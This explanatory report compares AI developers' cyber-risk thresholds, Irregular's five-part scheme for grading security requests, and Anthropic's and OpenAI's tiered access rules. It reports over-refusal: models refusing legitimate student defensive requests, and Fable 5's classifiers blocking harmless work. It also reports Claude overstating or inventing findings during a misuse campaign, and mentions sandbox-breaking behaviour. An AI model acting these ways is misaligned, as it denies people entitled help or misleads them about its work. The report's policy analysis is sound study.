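The thresholds differ in whose ability they cover, what baseline they use, what defences the attacker faces, and whether they describe an ability or an outcome.

| Developer | Whose ability | Baseline | Target | Ability or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive security | Other publicly available research or tools | New, high-value vulnerabilities | Ability |
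| Anthropic, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum | Nobody in particular | Not stated | Not stated, though one example is intrusion into networks | Ability |
| Google | Nobody in particular | A world without generative AI | Not stated | Ability, defined by the harm expected from it |
| Meta | State and non-state attackers, of high and low skill | Comparable models serve as a reference class | In the earlier version, a fully patched corporate network or popular, well-secured software | Outcome |
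| Microsoft | Mostly people of low to medium skill; experts at Critical | Current tools and information, including downloadable models | Critical infrastructure at High, hardened targets at Critical | Ability |
| OpenAI | Small organisations in the middle tier; the model alone in the top tier | Public resources define the bottom tier | "Reasonably hardened" targets, then hardened critical systems | Ability |

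Most developers worry about attackers with limited skill. The Frontier Model Forum observes that frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these may be able to do the most damage. One argument for the omission is that such groups may gain less knowledge from a model because they already have the expertise. A model could still save them time, however, since even the best-staffed group has a limited number of people to search for flaws. The Forum also leaves open whether thresholds should count many small gains spread across novices or one large gain by a single attacker.

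The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's High threshold vague and objected that it requires "automating", when models might greatly boost human attackers well before they can automate anything. The threshold is defined as removing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and automation appears only in the two examples. But because both examples involve automation, an assessor could easily treat it as a requirement. The newer OpenAI document partly answers the objection by adding "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which brings human attackers into the definition, but it keeps the same two examples.

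The developers measure uplift against different baselines, so they would reach different verdicts on a new model that finds flaws no better than a free, downloadable one. Microsoft considers uplift beyond currently available tools, including downloadable models, so it would find that the new model adds almost nothing. Google compares against a world without generative AI, so it would count all of the new model's uplift, including what the free model already provides. Amazon's baseline, "publicly available research or tools", could support either verdict, depending on whether a downloadable model counts as a tool.

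Google's stricter baseline does not necessarily lead to a stricter decision. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and less well protected, and so could still release the new model. But it would first have to acknowledge that the model had reached the threshold and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that release is acceptably safe. Microsoft could reach the same decision by rating the model lower at the start. Google's order of steps therefore leaves a better record of a slow rise in what AI can do for attackers.

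Some developers fix the baseline to a date, but only for risks other than cyber attacks. OpenAI measures a model's help with chemical and biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. OpenAI's cyber tiers have no such date. A fixed date would be awkward in cyber security because the targets change too. An exploit that would have worked on most servers in 2021 may work on very few now, so comparing today's attackers with those of 2021 mixes the effect of AI with five years of changes in software and defences.

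Developers also describe targets in terms that are open to interpretation, such as "hardened", "patched" or "best-practice-protected", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what best practice is. One assessor may consider a company network reasonably hardened while another considers it neglected. The target still matters, because a model that can break into systems nobody has maintained for years may add very little to what attackers can already do.

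Most developers prefer thresholds based on ability because ability is easier to test. Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but they depend on more than the model. One of Meta's earlier outcomes was the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". A model could cross that threshold without improving if software makers patched more slowly. Google's threshold is worded as an ability, but assessors have to estimate harm to apply it, because the uplift must be enough to add "expected harm at severe scale".

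The hospital plan described earlier, which does not fit neatly into either Microsoft's Medium or High level, would probably belong in OpenAI's lowest tier. Like Microsoft's lowest level, that tier includes help equivalent to public resources, but it also includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods, such as advice on keeping a campaign going for longer. The plan is correct and specific to one hospital, but it uses known techniques and neither removes a bottleneck to attacking at scale nor automates anything.

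### What evidence would show significant uplift

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote most of these thresholds, says that companies are hard to compare because "significant" uplift is ambiguous. It suggests that developers try to agree on a meaning but does not propose one. It also lists as open questions how much evidence is needed to decide that a model has crossed a threshold, and how test scores translate into risk.

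In place of a definition, the Forum offers five tasks that tend to hold attackers back. A developer should ask whether the model does any of them "significantly better than other available baseline resources":

- helping to plan an attack, for example by collecting information on particular targets
- finding a new zero-day exploit, alone or with a person
- developing complex malware, alone or with a person
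- gaining higher privileges or moving through a network after breaking in
- planning and carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target without human help

The list uses the word "significantly" again, so the problem of defining it moves from the threshold to the tests. This is still an improvement, because testers can at least compare a model with a search engine on a specific task. But some of the five tasks are much stronger evidence of danger than others. The Forum's first example of attack planning is gathering publicly available information about cyber threats, which is almost exactly how Microsoft describes a Low model. A model could be far better than a search engine at this and still be harmless. Attacking a hardened target unaided would nearly be enough on its own to show that a model had crossed the threshold. The Forum advises developers to weigh the tasks together and not to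 rely on any single test.

Developers also need a rule for uncertain results. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It applied this standard to its Astra model in August, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to elicit them. If another developer used the same threshold wording but required proof, its threshold would be much harder to reach.

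### How Amazon assessed Nova Premier in 2025

Amazon's assessment of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, is an early published example of a developer applying one of these thresholds. The model would cross the threshold if it provided material uplift, beyond other public research or tools, that would let a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) describes two automated tests and two conducted by human experts.

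For the automated tests, the team gave Nova Premier a collection of public questions on cyber security and 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, and counted how many it solved in a single response. It scored clearly higher than the previous model, Nova Pro, on the questions but solved no more of the challenges. The team concluded that greater knowledge of security had not made the model better at carrying out attacks.

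For the expert tests, Amazon's own security staff tried to get Nova Premier to help them develop malware that would evade detection. They also had it look for serious flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source programs. When requests became advanced, the model refused or Amazon's content filters blocked them. The staff concluded that the model met the company's safety requirements, and Amazon declared it safe to release.

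The filters make these results hard to interpret. In one capture-the-flag challenge, the model outlined a sound approach, but the filters cut it off before it could produce the exploit. In several others, it described the right method but did not carry it out. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this probably reflected safety training rather than a lack of technical knowledge. If so, the challenge scores partly measured the effect of that training, which a jailbreak might have removed. Nobody reports running the test with the safeguards off, so the results cannot show which explanation is correct. METR, an independent evaluator that reviewed Amazon's separate tests of automated AI research, noticed active filters there too and recommended repeating some of those tests without them.

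The tests also left out much of what the threshold covers. Amazon reports no cyber trial in which moderately skilled people worked with and without the model, so it had no direct measure of uplift. It compared Nova Premier with Nova Pro rather than with the public research and tools named in the threshold. Outside experts reviewed the results on biological weapons and automated research, but the published account mentions only Amazon's own teams for cyber. Searching for flaws already found and patched is also a weaker test than searching for unknown ones, because the model's training data may include the fix.

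The conclusion may well have been right, because a model that often failed to finish public challenges was unlikely to automate the exploitation of new, high-value vulnerabilities. But that reasoning no longer holds once models do well on the challenges. Amazon has since assessed newer models, including Nova 2.0 Lite, so the Nova Premier results are weak evidence about its current products. They are more useful as an example of how loosely a developer's tests could match its own threshold in 2025.

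### Official and legal definitions

Governments have defined AI cyber risk mostly in broad terms. NIST's draft guide covers "dual-use foundation models", a term from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order's definition included models that could enable powerful cyber operations by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. The guide explains how to assess misuse but leaves developers to decide how much risk is too much.

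The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists cyber offence among four risks they must assess. OpenAI's definition follows the code almost word for word. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical systems, and gives two routes to them: "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact of an operation. The second route includes help for experts, which many company thresholds neglect. The code also requires developers to describe measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but it does not define "significantly" either.

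California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, and cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A model that coached a novice through an attack on a power grid would therefore fall outside the cyber part of the definition, however much damage followed. By contrast, the Forum found that company thresholds usually cover both autonomous attacks and help for non-experts.

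The law also has an explicit baseline, which excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This excludes the risk from an exploit on a public website, but not from one that people can get only from a rival company's chatbot. The baseline is close to Google's and quite different from Microsoft's.

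New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Those rules now influence company frameworks in turn, since Microsoft tests any model the rules cover.

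Neither state's law sets a limit on acceptable cyber uplift. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it explained that developers would face financial penalties for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. This makes published thresholds enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which make a broken commitment hard to prove.

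## Irregular's five-part grading of cybersecurity requests

Many of the safeguards that developers add to their models work on one request at a time, and a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" doesn't help much in deciding whether to answer a particular engineer's question. Linder and colleagues address this narrower problem in a February 2026 paper that proposes a way of grading requests, which each developer can use to build its own rules about what to refuse. Most of the team work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded part of the research.

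*Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's summary of the work, argues that existing rules produce inconsistent decisions because they rely on broad topic bans, stated intent and fixed lists of "offensive" capabilities. In one comparison, three leading models refused to collect data from websites that try to block automated copying, but agreed to gather passwords from a company's cloud storage and erase the records of doing so, which is plainly more dangerous.

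### What a stated reason is worth

Linder and colleagues ignore stated reasons because attackers can invent them. Even a true reason may not help an honest user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 21.8% when students mentioned that they had permission and 11.6% when they did not mention it. Mentioning permission clearly did not stop the models from refusing, but it may not explain the whole gap, because students may have mentioned it more often when a task sounded suspicious.

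Campbell and colleagues conclude that models should get better at working out a user's intent, partly from the rest of the conversation. Linder and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably deduce intent from a request alone. Both can be right, because a user's history may be informative even if their stated reason isn't. The competition results also support grading requests for their value to defenders. The models refused most often when students wanted help hardening their systems against attack (43.8% of the time). Linder and colleagues put a broad request of this kind at the top of their scale for defensive benefit.

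### The five dimensions

The scheme aims to preserve a model's value to defenders and limit its value to attackers. Linder and colleagues divide these two aims into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the grader judges | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the work of an attack the model would do | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
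| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user meant to attack | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would demonstrate | Technical non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (about 3–10 years); expert (about 10 years or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
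| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make very similar requests | Extremely rare or no legitimate use; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

The levels of the five parts allow 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,600 combinations. To grade offensive risk, an expert considers what kind of harm could follow, how far and how fast it could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether defenders would notice in time. A request has to match only some of a level's descriptions to be graded at that level.

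An answer's value to an attacker depends on how much it raises an attack's chance of success and how much harm the attack would do. Contribution and complexity together represent the first factor, and offensive risk represents the second. The two factors overlap somewhat because offensive risk, by definition, includes likelihood as well as severity, so a grader could count likelihood twice.

An answer may also be useful in several attacks, in which case Linder and colleagues let the developer either average the grades across them or use the worst case. If an answer could support nine petty attacks and one on a power grid, the worst case would be the grade for the power grid attack, while averaging would mostly reflect the petty ones.

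The experts arrived at the five dimensions by trial and error. They wrote benign, malicious and dual-use sample requests and graded them on a draft set of dimensions. They then looked for counterexamples, meaning requests with identical grades that a reasonable policy might treat differently. Each counterexample led them to add a dimension or redefine a level, and they stopped when they could find no more obvious ones.

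The extra dimensions can separate requests that ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, puts in the same category. For example, two requests are about making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a specialised network device. Linder and colleagues' experts graded the Windows request as low risk, apprentice complexity and quite common, and the network device request as medium risk, expert complexity and quite uncommon. Both requests got the same grades for contribution and defensive benefit.

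This process shows that the dimensions can distinguish between the cases these experts thought of. Linder and colleagues therefore describe the scheme as a synthesis of expert judgement and do not claim that it is an objective measure. They did not test whether a policy based on the grades would stop more attackers or hinder fewer defenders than existing rules.

### Four requests about one codebase

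The paper illustrates the contribution scale with four requests about the same private codebase, meaning source code that its owner has not published. The first is to check the code for syntax errors, which contributes nothing or almost nothing to an attack. The second is to scan it for common security flaws. Its contribution is minimal, because a list of flaws could help an attacker but leaves most of the work undone.

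The third request adds exploits for any flaws the model finds. The grade rises to meaningful because the model now does the main technical work, though the attacker still has to use the result. The fourth adds attacks on real targets, and its grade is full or near-full automation.

The grade depends on the amount of work left, not the number of steps left. A model that completed four quick steps but left one that would take a skilled person six months would have contributed little. In this respect the scale resembles a bottleneck analysis, although Linder and colleagues do not try to identify the bottlenecks in each attack.

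The hardest decision is probably between the second and third requests. A company's engineer may want a working exploit to prove to colleagues that a flaw needs fixing. That request gets the same contribution grade as the same request from someone who stole the code, so a developer that wants to help the engineer has to rely on the other four dimensions.

Separate grades also make some cases easier to describe than a single scale does. The plan for attacking a named hospital, which fits awkwardly between Microsoft's Medium and High levels, would probably get a minimal or meaningful grade for contribution and a very high grade for risk. Microsoft's levels combine the amounts of help and harm in one rating, so an assessor has to decide which matters more.

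### Different policies, different decisions

The grades do not determine what a model should refuse. Linder and colleagues give three example policies, each a short decision tree, and recommend none of them. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five dimensions. The table applies the three policies to some of the paper's examples.

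| Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency | Strict policy | Middle policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or almost none | Low | Practitioner | Significant | Quite common | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| None or almost none | Medium | Practitioner | Significant | Quite uncommon | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Meaningful | Medium | Apprentice | Significant | Quite common | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
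| Meaningful | Medium | Apprentice | Significant | Quite uncommon | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| Meaningful | High | Expert | Negligible | Quite uncommon | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The second row is a request to review the settings of an organisation's internet domain and suggest better protections. It contributes almost nothing to an attack, but its risk is medium, so a model under the strict policy would refuse it. Linder and colleagues accept that this policy is certain to block many useful defensive requests. Applied literally, it would even stop a model from converting pictures between formats, because they grade that task's defensive benefit as negligible.

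The third and fourth rows differ only in how often legitimate users are thought to make the request, and this changes the middle policy's decision. Complexity has less visible influence. Three of the paper's examples differ only in complexity (apprentice, practitioner and expert), and each policy treats all three the same way.

Even the permissive policy might have been stricter than many models were in practice in 2026. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, proposed separate criteria for refusal and tested eight leading models as agents on web-based attack tasks. Six of them almost never refused.

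### Why complexity is not uplift

Technical complexity comes closest to measuring the quality of information, because it describes the expertise in the answer itself. The other dimensions describe what the answer could lead to, or how ordinary the request is. Complexity also partly indicates scarcity, since few people can produce expert-level work such as finding a new vulnerability.

The grader has to assume that the model answers fully and correctly. A request for expert-level work gets the same grade whether the model would do the work perfectly or produce nonsense. This makes sense for a refusal rule, which has to apply before there is an answer and should still apply when a better model comes out. But it means the grades don't measure accuracy or reliability, which are two of the main things people mean by high-quality information.

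Complexity also does not measure uplift, because the grader does not know what the user could already do. If a novice and an experienced specialist receive the same expert-level exploit, the complexity grade is "expert" in both cases. But the exploit may let the novice attempt something that was out of reach, while it may save the specialist only a few days.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift relative to conventional tools, so a grader estimating it would need to know about both the user and the tools. Linder and colleagues suggest a future dimension, "technical complexity uplift", for the gap between the user's present abilities and the expertise the model provides. If the four complexity levels were numbered from 1 to 4, an expert-level answer would have an uplift of three levels for a non-expert and zero for an expert, though zero would be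 too low because the expert still saves time.

This gap is hard to measure because a single request seldom reveals how skilled the user is. Developers could learn more by verifying users' identities, and Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified professionals wider access, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. But even a verified job title is only a rough guide to what someone could do without the model.

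Linder and colleagues count complexity towards both the offensive and the defensive value of an answer, because complex help can also be more valuable to an inexperienced defender. High complexity alone is therefore not a reason to refuse.

### Disagreement and guesswork

Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement about contribution grades, though they give no figures. Complexity was harder to grade. For example, their experts could not agree whether extracting data from a file that holds Windows passwords requires an apprentice or a practitioner. The researchers recommend combining grades from several people, but a product with millions of users would need software to do the grading, and they leave open how to build it.

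For the test of AI models in *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 300 candidate requests and kept only the 150 that all three accepted. The experts did not necessarily disagree about the other half, since some of those requests may have been unclear or unsuitable for the test. A deployed model, however, still has to respond to requests like the ones they excluded.

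Frequency is the least reliable of the five grades. Linder and colleagues call it highly subjective because experts judge it by the organisations they have worked in, and they recommend using data on real requests instead. They also have no firm rule for when two requests are similar enough to count together. These weaknesses are serious because, in the table, frequency alone can determine whether a model answers.

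Even perfect data on legitimate use would not show how often attackers make the same request. Suppose a model receives one kind of request 1,000 times a day from legitimate users and 100 times from attackers, and another kind ten times a day from legitimate users and never from attackers. The first kind looks safer if only legitimate requests are counted, although about 9% of all requests of that kind are malicious. Linder and colleagues suggest adding a grade for malicious frequency, but this would be even harder to estimate than legitimate frequency because attackers usually hide what they are doing.

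Some of the published grades are also hard to defend. One request in an appendix to the paper is to copy all of a company's customer records to an outside server without the usual approval. The experts graded its defensive benefit as high and considered it quite common among legitimate users (the appendix uses slightly different names for the levels). A policy that relied on these grades might well allow the request.

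### Harm spread over many requests

The scheme's most serious weakness is that it grades each request separately. If ten requests each contribute a tenth of the work of an attack, a grader might reasonably mark every one as minimal, and neither the average grade nor the worst one would show that together they supply the whole attack. Linder and colleagues recognise this problem and call their framework necessary but not sufficient. They recommend that developers also monitor what requests add up to over time.

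Irregular's main real example is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model, Claude, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the group.

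Anthropic reports that the group behind the operation relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security software, and that its own development work went mainly into connecting these tools to Claude. Many individual requests might therefore have received modest grades for complexity as well as contribution. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude.

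One alternative is to grade the user's activity as a whole. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The group behind the 2025 operation scored 100. It had used 30 different attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts had used more. The group differed in how it had combined the techniques into a largely automated operation.

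Anthropic already knew that this operation had succeeded when Guru and colleagues scored it, so the result does not show that the method would have caught the group earlier. In the wider data, the correlation between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Developers who looked mainly for sophisticated users would miss many of the accounts that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

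Linder and colleagues add up defensive value across all users but assess offensive value one answer at a time, partly because they expect a small number of highly capable attackers to do most of the harm. Anthropic's more recent *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points to a broader threat. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers used to have over lone criminals. If so, small gains spread across many weaker attackers deserve more weight than the scheme gives them.

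*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, 2026) focused on low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's tools, known in security slang as "script kiddies". It tested ten models on the steps of eight simple attack tasks and found that they rarely refused, even though they recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most produced complete, working code.

The researchers then ran a trial in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis compared results task by task and estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would outperform a random one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. This result was not statistically significant (confidence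 interval 46% to 72%).

The trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest advantage, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain. The trial is also a reason not to dismiss requests of low technical complexity. Che and colleagues chose tasks that novices could realistically attempt and compared the AI-written code with internet access, which Linder and colleagues expect to make simple help redundant. The novices still seem to have benefited, perhaps because finding suitable code and getting it to work is difficult for someone who has never done it.

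Models can take earlier requests into account. Yang and colleagues found that eight models fully complied with 57% of requests when earlier steps of the task were visible in the same conversation, and with 74% when the request stood alone. To judge longer operations this way, a developer has to keep and analyse much more of its users' activity, including that of the large majority who are not attacking anyone.

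## What Anthropic and OpenAI block, allow and reserve for verified users

Linder and colleagues left each developer to decide which grades of request to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both decided this for products that anyone can use, and have published a good deal about what they block and allow.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a small group of organisations that defend important software Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic said it was worried that the model could help malicious actors more than other sources, such as search engines, would. Classifiers therefore check requests to Fable 5, and when they detect a risky cyber request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

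### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic withdrew both models three days later because of US export controls. After restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list includes penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Reason for the category | What the classifiers should do |
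|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the harm could be very great | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving between machines in a network, finding vulnerabilities that other models miss | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack, and only context separates the two | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
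| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, gathering public information, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | People use it more for defence than for attack | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | It improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

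Anthropic separates prohibited from high-risk work by whether attackers or defenders gain more. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including ways of evading security software. Its older help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, described prohibited activities as having little or no legitimate defensive use. The newer rationale is more accurate but harder to apply, because someone has to weigh the benefit to defenders against the harm.

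Anthropic says that high-risk work should be judged by who is doing it and with what authorisation. Fable 5's classifiers cannot determine either, so they block legitimate penetration testers as well as attackers. Anthropic presents this blocking as temporary.

None of the categories explicitly includes attack planning. Gathering public information about a hospital's computer systems would count as low-risk dual use, but a plan for breaking into them would probably count as hacking, which is high-risk. The classifiers seem to cover some planning. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Each was a single request, so the result is little evidence of how the safeguards handle a plan that someone assembles from many innocent-looking questions.

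### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Under its rule on vulnerabilities, Anthropic treats finding a flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find it. It aims to block the search for flaws that those models can't find, which it calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding". It also blocks the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for exploits that other models could write.

Anthropic defends the difference by citing a long-standing view in the security community that vulnerability reports help defenders, who learn what to fix, more than they help attackers. It adds that the US government takes the same position on responsible disclosure. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, so Anthropic draws its strictest line between knowing about a flaw and having code that exploits it. Linder and colleagues' contribution scale rises from minimal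 to meaningful at the same point.

Under this rule, a bug report that only Fable 5 could write in June might become low-risk by December if a rival releases a better model. The same reasoning doesn't apply to exploits, so the classifiers should block even a copy of one that has long been public, although it gives little uplift.

The baseline is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance what a search will find. A request to check a program for flaws looks the same whether the worst flaw is obvious or every expert has missed it for a decade. Anthropic describes its target as very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can identify. Complexity is a reasonable sign that information is scarce, but information about a simple flaw can also be scarce if nobody has examined that part of the program.

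Figures for the later Mythos 5.2 give a rough idea of how much the rule covers. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's account of a comparison by an unnamed security firm, in which every other leading model tested missed the same one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If that ratio were typical, about 17% of the model's findings would be high-uplift and the rest low-risk. But the ratio comes from one firm's work, and leading models are not necessarily widely available.

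Anthropic also tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Anyone can use Opus 5.5, but only with the safeguards on, so it is unclear whether its full ability should count towards the baseline. Counting it may lead Anthropic to treat a finding as available elsewhere when attackers cannot get it. Excluding it means that every safeguard on one model makes the next model's findings look scarcer.

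### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. With this margin, the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material.

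Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 requests, ten of them from attackers. At one setting, it blocks nine of the ten and 100 harmless requests. A stricter setting blocks all ten but also 1,000 harmless requests. Whether stopping the last attacker justifies blocking 900 more harmless requests depends on what that attacker would have done and how much the honest users needed the answers.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal but said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This average includes people who use Fable 5 for essays or spreadsheets, and it also counts blocks in biology and other fields. If 3% of all sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be 3%, even though the product would be nearly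 useless to security staff.

When Anthropic restored the model in July, it added a classifier aimed at the behaviour that had led to the withdrawal, and acknowledged that this flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Understanding AI's commentary *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* had already described Fable 5's filters as "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model.

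Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks twice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. In early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks across all subjects and about 60% fewer in cyber security than with 5.1. If both reductions applied in full, a user who met 100 cyber blocks before the first change would have met about 40 after it and 16 after the second.

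That calculation probably overstates the improvement, since the first figure applied only to some users and the second came from early testing. Neither figure measures how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. The categories have changed much less than the number of interruptions. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, and still routes blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the improvement must come from a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones.

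### One request, different answers at OpenAI

A month before Fable 5 appeared, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the answer to a request depended on the user's level of access. The first request was for a documented proof of concept for a serious, publicly known flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. The second was to try the exploit on a live system.

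| Access level | Proof of concept for the known flaw | Test on a live system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Flags the conversation, or declines and offers defensive help such as a check for vulnerable versions | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Writes the exploit and its documentation | Declines and offers to help check systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Prepares the test and reports success against a practice system |

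The models' ability does not explain these differences. The first two rows use the same model, and OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it much more capable. The user with default access could have received an equally good exploit if OpenAI had trusted them with it. But OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate its policy, so they do not show how often the models answer correctly or make mistakes at each access level.

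Trusted access made it easier for users to get help with malware analysis or finding vulnerabilities, but even at the higher access levels, OpenAI blocked requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cyber security products. OpenAI offers Standard access to everyone, Daybreak Blue for most security teams, and Daybreak Red for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, apart from some existing exceptions. After approval, the user or an administrator still has to switch on the reduced refusals. Customers may not pass their access on to their own clients.

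OpenAI's Daybreak also sets stricter approval requirements for stronger models, which could give more uplift, even when the request is the same. A user with Blue approval gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but gets the same treatment as the general public on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Users need Red approval to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, and a separate approval on top of that for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

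### Anthropic's verification tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" and announces three levels of verified access in place of one. The help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
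| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence, for example | Photo identification, or a company's registration details | Professional certificates, accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
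| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models and versions of Opus and Sonnet. Organisations that received early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing will move to the Specialized tier (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for that tier.

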